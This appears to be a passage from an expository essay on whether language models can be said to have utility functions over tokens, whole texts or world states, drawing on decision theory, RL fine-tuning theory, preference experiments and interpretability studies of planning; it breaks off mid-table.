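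Someone else in the thread insisted that the model "literally has a utility function", the one in its training code. This is right about pretraining, but it doesn't refute janus, because the two are talking about utility functions over different domains. A utility function over predictions favours spreading probability out when the network is uncertain. That behaviour is strange only for something that wants particular tokens or results.

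A further question is whether the trained network has adopted the log score as a goal. Davis, in a forum comment, sees no reason to think of training as an attempt to transfer a utility function from the loss to the network. On this account, training is curve fitting. It adjusts a function until its outputs match the data, which gives no reason to suppose that the function has matching the data as a goal.

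The essay's argument is weaker for today's chatbots than for the purely predictive networks it discusses, because developers train chatbots further by rewarding whole responses. After this training, a chatbot's next-token probabilities need not match the frequencies in any body of text.

### Logits as utilities with random noise

The claim that the finished network prefers some tokens to others has a precise version, which Buchanan and Foster (2026), in *The Innate Economic Preferences of Language Models*, take from economics. Economists often explain why a person chooses differently on different occasions by adding a random part to the utility of each option. For a language model, let the utility of token i be

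U(i) = u(i) + τ ε(i),

where u(i) is the logit, τ is the temperature and the ε(i) are independent random draws. Each draw comes from the standard Gumbel distribution, in which the chance of a value below x is exp(−e^(−x)). If the model always takes the token with the highest U, it picks each token with exactly the softmax probability. The proof goes as follows.

1. Fix the noise of token i at x. Token i beats token j if ε(j) is below x + (u(i) − u(j))/τ, and the chance of that is exp(−e^(−x) · e^((u(j) − u(i))/τ)).
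2. The draws are independent, so the chance that i beats every other token is the product of these terms over all j other than i.
3. Multiply by the probability density of x, which is e^(−x) · exp(−e^(−x)). The second factor is the term that the product would contain for j = i. The result is therefore e^(−x) · exp(−K e^(−x)), where K is the sum of e^((u(j) − u(i))/τ) over all tokens, including i.
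4. Integrate over x. Substituting t = e^(−x) leaves the integral of e^(−Kt) from zero to infinity, which is 1/K.
5. Multiplying the top and bottom of 1/K by exp(u(i)/τ) gives the softmax formula.

The proof assumes only that the logits are numbers, so it holds for a network with random weights as well as a trained one. Conversely, given any distribution in which every option has some chance, setting u(i) = τ log p(i) yields utilities that reproduce it. For a loaded die that lands on six half the time and on each other face a tenth of the time, this formula gives six a utility that is ln 5, or about 1.61, higher than that of any other face at a temperature of 1.

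This is another trivial attribution, like Shah's function on histories. Buchanan and Foster note that the ranking of tokens within one prompt is transitive by construction, since it is a ranking of numbers, so they look for evidence in comparisons between prompts instead.

### Separating the label from the clinic

In the clinic example, suppose the logit of "A" exceeds that of "B" by 1.0 when "A" sends the vaccine dose north, and by 0.2 after the labels are swapped. If the effects of label and clinic again add up, the label accounts for (1.0 + 0.2)/2 = 0.6 and the clinic for (1.0 − 0.2)/2 = 0.4. The next table gives the resulting chances at a temperature of 1, ignoring all other tokens.

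| Labels | Logit gap | Chance of "A" | Chance that the dose goes north |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 1.0 | 73% | 73% |
| Swapped | 0.2 | 55% | 45% |

"A" is the likelier token under both labelings, so swapping the labels changes the favoured clinic from north to south. Under greedy decoding, the model sends the dose north every time with the original labels and never with the swapped ones. The model consistently prefers the token "A", but its preference between clinics reverses unless one first removes the label's contribution.

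Buchanan and Foster remove it by asking every question twice, swapping the options the second time, and taking half the difference between the two gaps. Here, that leaves the clinic's 0.4.

### Twelve models choosing between portfolios

Their experiments involved seven open-weight models, whose logits they read directly, and five proprietary ones, for which they relied mainly on repeated samples. Each model chose between investment portfolios described by an expected return and a standard deviation (a measure of risk), replying at once with a single letter. Buchanan and Foster then computed six scores, all between 0 and 1:

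- Completeness is the total probability of the permitted letters.
- Reflexivity tests a menu on which both letters stand for the same portfolio. The score is twice the less likely letter's share, so an even split gives 1.
- Monotonicity is the proportion of pairs in which the model favours a portfolio with both a higher return and a lower risk.
- Transitivity is how often, when two of a model's preferences form a chain, the third comparison agrees with them instead of closing a cycle.
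- Continuity checks that the model passes through indifference as one portfolio gradually changes from worse than a fixed alternative to better.
- Independence of irrelevant alternatives tests whether the odds between two portfolios stay the same when a third, worse than both, joins the menu. If the log of the odds changes by D, the score is 2/(1 + e^|D|).

All twelve models scored 1.000 on monotonicity and continuity. The other four scores varied.

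| Model | Completeness | Reflexivity | Transitivity | Independence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 3 (14B) | 1.000 | 0.001 | 0.983 | 0.322 |
| Qwen 3 (8B) | 1.000 | 0.014 | 0.957 | 0.644 |
| Gemma 4 (31B) | 1.000 | 0.000 | 0.968 | 0.122 |
| Ministral 3 (8B) | 1.000 | 0.088 | 0.994 | 0.824 |
| Gemma 2 (9B) | 0.996 | 0.797 | 0.986 | 0.327 |
| Llama 3.1 (8B) | 0.902 | 0.836 | 0.994 | 0.920 |
| Llama 3.1 (70B) | 0.758 | 0.269 | 1.000 | 0.763 |
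| Claude 4.5 Haiku | 0.970 | 0.072 | 0.857 | 0.498 |
| Claude 4.6 Sonnet | 0.964 | 0.000 | 1.000 | 0.503 |
| GPT-4o | 0.998 | 0.009 | 1.000 | 0.301 |
| GPT-4o mini | 1.000 | 0.008 | 1.000 | 0.586 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite | 1.000 | 0.000 | 0.987 | 0.802 |

Coin tosses would score about 0.5 on transitivity, so even Claude 4.5 Haiku did much better than chance. Most of the models did poorly on reflexivity, putting nearly all their probability on one letter when offered two identical portfolios. Six of the seven open-weight models tended to favour the first option. When Buchanan and Foster used randomly chosen tokens as labels, the results hardly changed, which suggests that the position matters more than the letter "A".

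Adding a worse third portfolio also changed the odds between the original two, sometimes by a lot. In a single comparison, Gemma 4's independence score of 0.122 would mean the odds changed by a factor of about 15, and Llama 3.1 (8B)'s score of 0.920 would mean a factor of about 1.2. The odds can change because a menu with a third option is a new prompt, for which the network computes new logits. Within one prompt, softmax makes the odds between two tokens depend only on their own two logits.

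These two scores penalize decisive models. Multiplying all of a model's logits by ten would lower both scores without changing its rankings, and Gemma 4's logits respond to expected return almost forty times as strongly as those of Llama 3.1 (8B). Buchanan and Foster trained three copies of the Llama model to have the same attitude to risk but increasingly large logit gaps. As the gaps grew, the independence score fell from 0.948 to 0.857 and then to 0.496.

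The paper's main text plays down the reflexivity failures because the model gets the same portfolio whichever letter it picks, but the appendix gives a reason to take them more seriously. In it, Buchanan and Foster count how often the open-weight models chose the same position in both orders, so that the order decided which portfolio they got. This never happened in 1,260 comparisons where one portfolio was better on both return and risk. It happened in 14% of the comparisons where a higher return came with a higher risk, and in 42% of those where the two portfolios had equal fitted utilities. The order also decides the outcome in the clinic example, where a label effect of 0.6 outweighs a clinic effect of 0.4.

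The near-perfect transitivity also depends on the correction for position. A model that slightly prefers whichever option comes first could choose in a cycle among three equally good portfolios if each came first in one of the three pairings. Averaging over both orders would hide this cycle.

After the correction, Buchanan and Foster fitted a utility function to each model's choices:

V = μ − β(σ² + μ²),

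where μ is the expected return in percent, σ is the standard deviation and β measures aversion to risk. Every model had a positive β, ranging from about 0.003 to 0.011. To see what the difference amounts to, compare a portfolio with a return of 10% and a standard deviation of 30% to one with 5% and 10%. The riskier one has the higher utility if β is below 5/875, or about 0.0057. Gemma 4, at 0.0045, should therefore favour it, and Ministral 3, at 0.0114, should favour the safer one. With the fitted scale of each model's logits, the function predicts that at a temperature of 1 Gemma 4 takes the riskier portfolio about 83% of the time and Ministral 3 about 38%.

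These values changed little for some models when the questions changed. Gemma 4 had a β of 0.0045, 0.0044 and 0.0050 under three wordings of the prompt, and 0.0047 with a fresh random sample of portfolios. But Llama 3.1 (8B) had a β of 0.0091 with the original wording and 0.0002 when the prompt listed the same figures in a compact format. It is hard to say that this model has a single attitude to risk, because in the comparison above it should choose the safer portfolio under one wording and the riskier one under the other.

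The effect of position grew in all four models that Buchanan and Foster tested with reasoning before the answer, and in Qwen 3 (8B) it also changed direction. For Llama 3.1 (8B), being listed first was worth about 4.5 points of utility (roughly, percentage points of return) without reasoning and about 14 with it.

### Several tokens for one answer

Several tokens can represent the answer "A" in these experiments, because vocabularies usually contain versions of a letter with and without a leading space, and in upper and lower case. Buchanan and Foster found seven tokens in Llama 3.1's vocabulary that could count as the label "A" and eight as "B", and added up the probabilities for each label.

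If two versions of "A" both have logit u, the label as a whole has a logit of u + τ ln 2. At a temperature of 1, the second version adds 0.69, which is more than the label effect in the clinic example. This addition shrinks towards zero as the temperature falls. A model's apparent preference for the label "A" can therefore depend on the vocabulary and the temperature, even if every logit stays the same.

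Longer answers raise the same problem because one string can split into tokens in several ways. A vocabulary might allow "north" as a single token and also as "nor" followed by "th". If the model gives the single token a probability of 0.50, "nor" 0.10, and "th" after "nor" 0.40, it writes "north" with a probability of 0.50 + 0.10 × 0.40 = 0.54. *The Foundations of Tokenization* (2024) describes the general case, in which the probability of one text is spread over different token sequences.

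The number of ways to split a string into tokens grows exponentially with its length. *Where is the signal in tokenization space?* (2024) proves that computing a string's exact total probability over all these splits is #P-hard, so it is at least as difficult as counting all the solutions of a logical formula. In practice researchers use only the standard split, which seems mostly harmless for estimating probabilities. Chirkova, Kruszewski and colleagues (2023), in *Should you marginalize over possible tokenizations?*, found that ignoring the other splits changed the log-likelihood by no more than 0.5% in most cases, though by more for texts with long, complex words.

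For utilities, what the numbers are assigned to matters more than the size of the error. A utility function on tokens can give different values to two token sequences that a reader would see as the same text. If two models have different vocabularies, their utility functions also have different domains, so comparing their preferences requires first translating tokens into something the models share, such as strings or options.

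### Tokens that stand for options

The claim that a language model has a utility function over tokens is trivially true if a token's value can differ between contexts, because the logits are such a function. Requiring each token to have the same utility in every context would make the claim false of any working language model, since the next-token probabilities would then be the same after every text.

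One intermediate claim is that the option listed first gets a fixed bonus on every menu. The portfolio experiments count against it. In Qwen 3 (8B), the measured bonus was 0.30 on one set of menus and averaged −0.99 on randomly drawn ones. In Ministral 3, the reflexivity score rose from 0.088 to 0.725 when the prompt was more compact. Even if the bonus had been constant, it would have applied to a position on a menu, and a token has such a position only when it stands for an option.

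In these experiments, the same portfolio can appear in several prompts, under either letter, in either position and next to different alternatives. The model's choices can therefore form cycles or reverse, which makes the scores informative. But the utilities belong to portfolios as the prompt describes them, and the letters are only a way of choosing one.

Buchanan and Foster made the same change of domain when they gave a model new preferences. They chose a value of β and trained Llama 3.1 (8B) until the logit gap between the letters matched the difference in utility between the portfolios. On new menus, a model trained towards a β of 0.0045 had a measured β of 0.00456. To give the model a utility function over portfolios, they also had to train away most of its preference between the tokens, so they penalised any leaning towards one letter when both stood for the same portfolio. The reflexivity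 score rose from 0.836 to 0.987.

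## Utility over whole texts

The clinic question and the portfolio menus required a one-letter reply, so choosing a token was almost the same as choosing a text. Most replies are much longer, and someone who prefers one essay to another need not have a preference about each word in it. This suggests assigning utility to the whole text and valuing each token by the text it leads to.

### Text generation as a decision process

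In reinforcement learning, which trains a system by rewarding it, generating a text is a Markov decision process. The state is the text so far, and each action adds one token to it and changes nothing else. Each token gets a reward, and the total reward of a response is the sum of these rewards. A reward for the finished text alone also fits, because one can assign it to the last token and give every earlier token 0.

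Blondel, Sander and colleagues (2025), in *Autoregressive Language Models are Secretly Energy-Based Models*, proved that any network's logits correspond to rewards of this kind. Let z(s, w) be the logit of token w after the text s, let r(s, w) be that token's immediate reward, and let s + w be the text with the token added. At a temperature of 1, the correspondence is

z(s, w) = r(s, w) + V(s + w), with V(s) = log Σ exp(z(s, v)),

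where the sum runs over all tokens v in the vocabulary. V(s) is the soft value of the text s. It is a smoothed version of the highest logit, which it always exceeds slightly when several tokens are possible. Nothing follows the end marker, so there the logit is just the immediate reward. Everywhere else, a token's logit is its own reward plus the soft value of the text it leads to.

The probability of a whole response follows in four steps.

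1. By the softmax formula, the log probability of token w after text s is z(s, w) − V(s).
2. Replacing z(s, w) turns this into r(s, w) + V(s + w) − V(s).
3. Add this up over all the tokens of a response. Each V(s + w) cancels against the −V(s) of the next step, which leaves only −V(x), where x is the prompt.
4. So log p(y) = R(y) − V(x), where R(y) is the total reward of the response y. The probability of a response is proportional to exp(R(y)).

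Logits can be converted to rewards and back. Subtracting V(s + w) from z(s, w) gives the rewards, which takes one sum over the vocabulary per token. Every next-token distribution therefore matches some reward on whole texts. Blondel and colleagues assume a maximum length, which guarantees that every response ends. Calculating the logits from the rewards requires starting at the ends of the texts and working backwards. This is feasible only for tiny examples, because a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens allows about 10^47 texts of ten tokens.

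### Four texts of two tokens

Suppose a model can write only "a" and "b" and always stops after two tokens. Let the rewards be R(aa) = 2, R(ab) = 0, R(ba) = 1 and R(bb) = 1, all given with the second token.

After "a", the logits are 2 for another "a" and 0 for "b", so the soft value of "a" is log(e² + 1) = 2.127. After "b", both logits are 1, so the soft value of "b" is log(e + e) = 1.693. These soft values are the logits of the first token. The probability that the model starts with "a" is therefore e^2.127/(e^2.127 + e^1.693) = 0.607, and the probability that it then adds another "a" is e²/(e² + 1) = 0.881. Multiplying the two gives "aa" a probability of 0.534.

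| Text | Reward | Probability | Log probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| aa | 2 | 0.534 | −0.627 |
| ab | 0 | 0.072 | −2.627 |
| ba | 1 | 0.197 | −1.627 |
| bb | 1 | 0.197 | −1.627 |

Adding 2.627, the soft value of the prompt, to each log probability gives back the rewards. Somebody who saw only the probabilities could therefore recover all four rewards up to an additive constant, without knowing how the model was produced.

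This is also why attributing a utility function over whole texts is as trivial as it was for single tokens. As long as no text has zero probability, the logarithms of the texts' probabilities will serve as rewards.

### Reward plus entropy

An agent that maximised expected reward in this example would write "aa" every time, but the model writes it barely more than half the time. The agent would have a reason to write something else only if another text were equally good, and even then it could always write the same one.

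What the model does maximise is expected reward plus entropy, just as ordinary sampling does with the logits of a single token.

| Policy | Expected reward | Entropy | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always "aa" | 2.000 | 0.000 | 2.000 |
| Each text equally often | 1.000 | 1.386 | 2.386 |
| The model | 1.462 | 1.164 | 2.627 |

The model's sum equals the soft value of the prompt. Any other policy's sum is lower by the average of log(p/p*) over the texts it produces, where p is that policy's probability for a text and p* is the model's. For the policy that always produces "aa", the difference is −log(0.534), or 0.627.

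The entropy term is a property of the model's whole distribution over texts, so the objective assigns numbers to distributions, and only its first part is a utility function on texts. Attributing the randomness to noise in the utilities, as with single tokens, avoids this, but then the model maximises the noisy utilities and often fails to write the text with the highest utility before noise.

Lowering the temperature does not always make the model a plain maximiser over texts either. If R(ba) and R(bb) are raised to 1.9, "aa" is still the best text and the most probable, at 0.340, but the model starts with "b" 61% of the time because two good texts begin that way. Greedy decoding therefore picks "b" and misses "aa". The soft value of a first token depends on both how many good continuations it has and how good the best one is.

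### Penalties for leaving a reference model

When developers train a language model by reward, they usually add a penalty for moving away from a reference model, which is typically the same network before this stage of training. Without it, training can find high-scoring responses that no longer read like sensible language. The objective is

expected reward − β × average of log(p(y)/p_ref(y)),

where p_ref is the reference model's probability for a response, the average is over the responses the trained model writes, and β sets the strength of the penalty. Tan and Hong (2025), in *A Theoretical Lens for RL-Tuned Language Models via Energy-Based Models*, set out the solution, which is

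p*(y) = p_ref(y) exp(R(y)/β) / Z,

where Z is whatever number makes the probabilities add up to one. To check it, solve this equation for the reward, which gives R(y) = β log(p*(y)/p_ref(y)) + β log Z. Putting this into the objective turns it into β log Z minus β times the average of log(p(y)/p*(y)). That average is never negative and is zero only when p equals p*.

The solution multiplies the reference probabilities by a factor that grows with the reward. With a large β, the trained model stays close to the reference. As β approaches zero, it puts all its probability on the highest-scoring texts, as a plain maximiser would. If the reference gives every text the same probability, the penalty reduces to an entropy bonus.

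Direct preference optimisation, a training method introduced in 2023, uses the same solution in reverse. Developers had usually fitted a separate reward model to people's choices between pairs of responses, then trained the language model on its scores. The standard assumption is that a person prefers response y to response y′ with probability 1/(1 + exp(R(y′) − R(y))). Substituting the expression for the reward into this formula cancels β log Z, because both responses answer the same prompt, and leaves β times the difference between the two responses' values of log(p/p_ref). Developers can then train the language model directly to make people's recorded choices likely, without a reward model. The quantity β log(p/p_ref) is known as the implicit reward.

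In *From r to Q** (2024), Rafailov, Hejna and colleagues moved this derivation from whole responses to single tokens. They noted that any language model's logits are the best possible estimates of total future reward for some reward function. They also calculated each token's implicit reward in a 2.8-billion-parameter model they had trained on summaries of Reddit posts. In one post, someone had been offered $38,000 for an entry-level job. When the researchers changed a summary to say $250,000 and a management job, the altered tokens stood out in the implicit rewards, although people had compared only whole summaries. This result is suggestive, but it is an illustration from a few examples and not a measurement.

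Another of their experiments bears on whether such a model maximises its implicit utility. Beam search keeps several partial texts and continues the most probable ones, so it finds texts with a higher total score than ordinary decoding does. With five beams, GPT-4 judged the model's summaries better than human-preferred ones 10 to 15 percentage points more often. Using more beams searches harder for high-scoring texts, but it made the summaries extremely long, and they won less often.

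### Two rival utilities for one model

The two objectives give different utility functions for the same model. If the model maximises reward plus entropy, its utility for a text is log p. If it maximises reward with a penalty for diverging from a reference model, its utility is β log(p/p_ref). Suppose, for the same four texts, that β is 1 and the reference model wrote "aa" 80% of the time.

| Text | Model | Reference model | log p | log(p/p_ref) |
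|---|---|---|---|---|
| aa | 0.534 | 0.80 | −0.63 | −0.40 |
| ab | 0.072 | 0.05 | −2.63 | 0.37 |
| ba | 0.197 | 0.05 | −1.63 | 1.37 |
| bb | 0.197 | 0.10 | −1.63 | 0.68 |

The text "aa" ranks highest under log p but lowest under log(p/p_ref), because training made it less common. Each function, paired with its own objective, reproduces the model's behaviour exactly, so sampling more texts from this model could not provide evidence for one over the other.

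For a developer who trained the model with a known penalty, log(p/p_ref) is the better choice because it recovers the reward used in training, to the extent that training found the optimum. An outside observer can take any utility function R and choose a reference model whose probabilities are proportional to p(y) exp(−R(y)). The solution above then gives back p. With a free choice of reference model, every utility function on texts therefore fits every language model that gives each text a nonzero probability.

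Some researchers treat log p as the reward even without an entropy objective in training. *Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning-Based LLM Reasoning* (2026), a survey, describes an "endogenous reward", equivalent in form to log probability, that one can calculate from the logits of any model trained to predict the next token. The derivation assumes that the training texts are near-optimal demonstrations by experts. This is a strong assumption for a general body of text because, as janus points out, the writers have incompatible aims.

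### What the behaviour leaves open

Even with the objective settled, a model's probabilities do not determine how the reward of a text divides among its tokens. Choose any function Φ that assigns a number to every partial text and 0 to every finished one, and replace each token's reward by

r′(s, w) = r(s, w) + Φ(s + w) − Φ(s).

This is called reward shaping. The added terms cancel along a text just as the soft values did, so the totals for all responses to a given prompt change by the same amount, and the best policy stays the same. Three ways of rewarding the tokens in the example show how much the divisions can differ.

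| Text | Reward at the end | Reward in advance | Log probabilities |
|---|---|---|---|
| aa | 0, then 2 | 2, then 0 | −0.50, then −0.13 |
| ab | 0, then 0 | 2, then −2 | −0.50, then −2.13 |
| ba | 0, then 1 | 1, then 0 | −0.93, then −0.69 |
| bb | 0, then 1 | 1, then 0 | −0.93, then −0.69 |

The first column of rewards suggests that the model is indifferent between the first tokens in themselves, the second that it strongly prefers to start with "a", and the third that it dislikes every token to some degree. Yet all three produce exactly the same behaviour. Rafailov and colleagues point out that adding a constant to all the logits at one position, which does not change the probabilities, amounts to such a change in Φ. Utilities for whole texts are therefore better determined by behaviour than utilities for the tokens inside them.

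However, this method can compare texts only when they answer the same prompt, because each prompt has its own unknown constant V(x), or β log Z in the version with a reference model. A model's probabilities may show that it favours one poem over another when asked for a poem, but they can't show whether it values that poem more than a good answer to a medical question. The model never chooses between those two, because the user chooses the prompt. The lack of comparisons across prompts is also why a utility function on whole texts could fit any pattern of replies to the original and swapped labels in the clinic example.

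A user who changes the temperature also changes the utilities, and by more than a choice of zero and unit. In the four-text example, the gap between "aa" and "ba" is half the gap between "aa" and "ab". Sampling each token at a temperature of 0.5 instead of 1 gives log probabilities with gaps of 1.54 and 4.00, a ratio of 0.39. Doubling all the rewards would have kept the ratio at one half. The ratio changes because the temperature acts on each token in turn, which sharpens the first choice without revising the soft values behind it.

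### Deriving utility from probability

Ortega and Braun (2009), in *A conversion between utility and information*, give a general argument for using log probability as utility. They want to describe systems that have no explicit reward but seem to favour some histories over others. They place three conditions on the reward of an event, given what has already happened:

- The reward is a real number.
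- The reward of two events together is the reward of one plus the reward of the other given the first. In their example, the reward of coffee and a croissant is the reward of the coffee plus the reward of a croissant for someone who has the coffee.
- One event has a higher reward than another exactly when it is more probable.

The third condition makes the reward an increasing function f of the event's probability. Since the probability of two events together is P(first) × P(second given first), the second condition requires f(xy) = f(x) + f(y). The only increasing functions that satisfy this are positive multiples of the logarithm. For a language model, the rewards of successive tokens then add up to the log probability of the whole text. Ortega and Braun also prove a converse, which turns given desirabilities d into probabilities proportional to exp(αd) for any positive α, a softmax with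 temperature 1/α.

The proof is sound, but the third condition assumes that a system wants more whatever it does more often, which a sceptic would deny. One of the two agents in the paper's example is a biased coin that lands on heads 90% of the time. The coin's reward for heads is log(0.9), or −0.11, and its reward for tails is −2.30, so by the paper's definition the coin prefers heads. *Information, Utility & Bounded Rationality* (2011) presents a later version of the theorem for a decision-maker who ought to give high-utility events more probability. That requirement is reasonable for someone who already has a utility function, but it doesn't show that everything with probabilities has one.

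The resulting rewards also differ from ordinary desires. An event that covers two possibilities is at least as probable as either of them, so its reward is at least as high. "The reply is an apology or an insult" therefore has at least as high a reward as "the reply is an apology", although a person hoping for an apology would prefer the second.

Length causes a further difficulty, since each extra token usually lowers a text's total log-probability. A text of two tokens with a probability of 0.5 each has a higher total than a text of ten tokens with a probability of 0.8 each (−1.39 against −2.23), but a lower average per token (−0.69 against −0.22). Ortega and Braun define the utility of a sequence as the average, because totals for endless sequences usually diverge. Averaging reverses the ranking of the two texts, although the model's behaviour is the same.

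### Whether the model plans

We might expect an agent that cares about the whole text to plan, picking early words for the sake of later ones. In the equation for the logits, each logit contains the soft value of the text ahead, but this doesn't show that the model plans. A soft value can be calculated for any model by summing over its possible outputs, even for a model that tosses a fair coin for each letter, and the network may contain nothing that resembles this sum.

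Blondel and colleagues conclude that next-token training does not rule out looking ahead, because a network that predicts the next token perfectly must in effect account for all possible continuations. In their view, the difficulty lies in reaching that optimum, whereas other researchers had argued that such training is inherently short-sighted. They checked the correspondence on very small artificial models, where it is possible to sum over all texts, and they acknowledge that a real network has to use only the preceding text to estimate the value of everything that might follow.

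Finding out whether a network plans requires looking inside it. *Detecting and Characterizing Planning in Language Models* (2025) contrasts planning with improvisation, in which a model writing a rhyming couplet composes the second line token by token without choosing the rhyming word in advance. In *Latent Planning Emerges with Scale*, Hanna and Ameisen (2026) set two conditions for planning. The network's representation of a later word must cause the network to write that word, and it must also shape the words leading up to it. They argue that a future word could be predictable from the network's internal activity even if the network isn't planning, just as one can predict the future output of a program that can write 0, 2, 4, 6 and so on without planning.

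The simplest test used prompts such as "Someone who handles financial records is". The natural continuation is "an accountant", and a model can choose correctly between "a" and "an" only if it has some information about the noun. Of five Qwen-3 models with 0.6 to 14 billion parameters, only the largest got more than 80% of the "an" cases right, and the two smallest always predicted "a".

Hanna and Ameisen then decomposed the networks' activity into features, components that each respond to roughly one concept, and found some for the coming noun. When they switched off features such as the one for "accountant", the models became less likely to write "an". When they multiplied the features' activity by five in cases that a model had got wrong, "an" became much more likely. The effects were much weaker when they held the network's other features fixed, so the noun's features did not just raise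 the logit of "an" directly. The models also chose correctly between "is" and "are" before a number they had yet to write. Hanna and Ameisen argue that this is less plausibly explained by the network treating the words as a single expression, as it might treat "an accountant".

For couplets, the evidence was weaker. Changing the features for a rhyme at the end of the first line led the larger models to end the second line with the new rhyme about 40% of the time, compared with about 60% for normal rhyming. But the models did not adapt the rest of the second line to the new rhyme. When the researchers removed the last word and had the model supply it while steering it towards the new rhyme, the model was no more likely to complete the altered line with that rhyme than the original line.

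Maar, Paperno and colleagues (2026) reached a more positive conclusion in *What's the plan?*, where they call implicit planning universal after testing 23 open-weight models with between 1 and 32 billion parameters. In one test, they added a vector to the network's activity at one token near the end of the first line. Given a first line ending in "wing", the model Gemma 2 9B wrote "Soaring above where true joy will sing" without the vector. With a vector for rhymes in "-ight", it wrote "Soaring above bathed in a golden light", so the words before the rhyme changed too. In another test, they deleted the first line and the final word of the second, and let the model complete what was left. Every model produced a word from the original rhyme family more often than chance.

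Part of the disagreement may come from where the experimenters intervened. In *Where's the Plan?*, Ma and Rui (2026) replaced the internal activity at one token with activity from a couplet with a different rhyme. In Gemma-3-27B, doing this at the line break changed the rhyme in up to 63% of samples. In every other model they tested, with up to 70 billion parameters, it had almost no effect, though they could often read rhyme information from the activity there. Intervening at the last word of the first line did change the rhyme, so these models apparently refer back to that word while they write. An intervention on "wing" may therefore change the word the model has to rhyme with, rather than a plan. Maar and colleagues' test with the first line deleted avoids this problem, so it is better evidence that the model prepares for the rhyme in earlier words.

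Language models thus do some planning, mostly over a few tokens, and larger models do more. This makes it more reasonable to say that later text matters to the choice of a token. It is still far from finding a utility function over whole responses, because a plan for one word is compatible with many different responses. Hanna and Ameisen suggest that training on a model's own outputs may create more pressure to plan. In pretraining, the next token comes from the training text regardless of what the model predicted, so a poor choice of "a" does little harm. When developers reward a model for a complete response of its own, the model must continue from the words it has already produced.

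### Good moves in conversation

In *What are large language models doing?* (2024), the philosopher Keith Frankish defends an interpretation of chatbots that fits this domain well. He takes an interpretationist view of beliefs and desires, on which we should attribute them only when doing so gives predictions we could not in practice get otherwise, and should attribute no more than those predictions need.

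Frankish asked ChatGPT 3.5 where the novelist Balzac got married. It named Berdychiv in Ukraine, then gave suitable answers about whether Balzac was in Rome on his wedding day, where the bride was, and where an admirer of Balzac should travel. The easiest way to roughly predict these replies is to attribute to ChatGPT the belief that Balzac got married in Berdychiv. Desires are harder to attribute. People inform and warn each other because they have needs and depend on other people, but Frankish argues that a chatbot has no needs that informing anyone would serve.

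A chess program has no such needs either, but we predict its moves by supposing that it wants to play chess. Frankish proposes that a chatbot similarly wants to play a "chat game", in which the player receives text and must respond cooperatively by the standards of human conversation. The philosopher Paul Grice described these standards as being suitably informative, truthful, relevant and clear. Instructions can adjust the rules, for instance by asking for fiction. On this account, chatbots have many beliefs but only one desire, which makes them "cognitively rich but conatively bankrupt".

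The desire concerns responses to prompts, so its natural domain is whole texts. Frankish considers next-word prediction as an alternative goal and rejects it as less useful. Predicting the Balzac answers that way would require attributing to the chatbot detailed beliefs about which word follows which, with hardly any advantage over knowing how engineers designed the system. If we instead assume that the chatbot is playing the chat game, we can predict that it will give the same information in new words when somebody rephrases the question.

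The proposal has more content than a function fitted to texts, because Grice described good conversation long before chatbots existed. A chatbot that regularly answered questions about Balzac with remarks on the weather would count against it. But refusing a request for dangerous information is also uncooperative by Grice's standards, and predicting it requires adding a rule to the game. If one can add a rule for every departure, the attribution gradually loses its content.

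Truthfulness also depends on facts outside the text. If a prime minister resigns, yesterday's good answer to "Who is the prime minister?" becomes a bad one, though the prompt and response are the same. A utility function on texts has to assign that pair one number, so it can express the chat game only if the facts are held fixed.

Frankish does not interpret people as players of the chat game because their speech is part of a larger pattern of behaviour, and we need to attribute more desires to them to predict it. This limits how far the argument applies to current systems. Many language models now also run programs, edit files and send messages, which by the same principle could justify attributing further desires to them.

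### Restrictions that behaviour could contradict

A utility function on texts becomes testable once someone restricts it before looking at the model's probabilities, most directly by fixing the reward. Suppose developers give a reward of 1 to correct answers to a mathematics problem and 0 to wrong ones, with a penalty strength β of 0.5. According to the solution with a reference model, training should multiply the probability of every correct answer, relative to the wrong ones, by the same factor.

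| Answer | Reference model | Predicted after training |
|---|---|---|
| Correct, short proof | 0.20 | 0.51 |
| Correct, long proof | 0.10 | 0.25 |
| Wrong | 0.70 | 0.24 |

The short proof should still be twice as likely as the long one, whatever the value of β. This prediction can be tested against the model's outputs. If the trained model wrote the short proof 70% of the time and the long one 5% of the time, no utility function that depended only on correctness would fit, given this reference and this objective. That could be because the utility function depends on something besides correctness, or because training stopped short of the optimum.

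Another restriction is that the utility must assign the same value to paraphrases. Under the entropy objective, two replies with the same meaning would then need the same probability, but any fluent model gives natural wording a higher probability than clumsy wording. The restriction is more plausible with a reference model. If training raises the probability of one wording from 0.010 to 0.050, it should also raise that of an equivalent wording fivefold, for example from 0.002 to 0.010. Applying this test requires deciding which texts mean the same on some basis other than the model's probabilities.

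Tan and Hong provide a restriction that connects different prompts. They consider a model that revises drafts, and assume that the reward for turning draft f into draft g is h(g) − h(f), where h measures quality. They also assume that before this training the model's tendency to turn f into g, compared with the reverse, depended only on how common the two drafts were in the data. They prove that the trained model then has a function W on drafts such that

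P(f to g) / P(g to f) = exp(W(f) − W(g)).

The W terms cancel around any loop of three drafts, so the probability of going round the loop one way must equal the probability of going round it the other way. If the model turns f into g, g into k and k into f with a probability of 0.5 each, and makes each reverse change with a probability of 0.1, the two products are 0.125 and 0.001, so at least one of the assumptions is false. The model's choices can form a cycle here because the same draft is both something it writes and something it starts from. No such cycle is possible under a utility function that gives every prompt its own unrelated numbers.

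## Utility over states of the world

A utility function on texts becomes testable when someone restricts it, and an obvious restriction is that a text's value depends only on its effects. In the clinic example, the model would then care about where the vaccine dose ends up, whatever reply sends it there. A message to the driver in English and one in French would be worth the same to it if both gave the dose the same chances of reaching each clinic. The value of a text x is then

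U(x) = Σ P(s | x) u(s),

where the sum runs over world states s, u(s) is the utility of a state, and P(s | x) is the probability the model gives to that state if it writes x. Two texts with the same probabilities for every state must have the same value.

The claim that a model maximises expected utility over world states excludes no behaviour if an observer may choose the model's beliefs freely. Suppose there are only two states, a good one with utility 1 and a bad one with utility 0. The expected utility U(x) of a text x is then the probability of the good state given x, and the observer can pick these probabilities to produce any ranking of texts. Even a model that always replies "A" would fit the claim if the observer assigned it the belief that "A" always has the best effects. To test the claim, we need evidence about the model's beliefs that doesn't come from the choices we want to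 explain.

We also have to limit what counts as an effect. Companies often store what their models write, so two different texts leave different records and never have exactly the same effects. The restriction therefore assumes that the model doesn't care about the records.

### Savage's states, acts and consequences

Leonard Savage's theory infers an agent's beliefs from its preferences. He divided a decision into states, consequences and acts. States are facts that the agent is unsure about and can't control. Consequences are what it cares about, so they have the utilities. An act is a function that assigns a consequence to each state. (World states in the sense used so far correspond to Savage's consequences, since both describe everything the agent cares about.)

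| Act | If the van runs | If the van breaks down |
|---|---|---|
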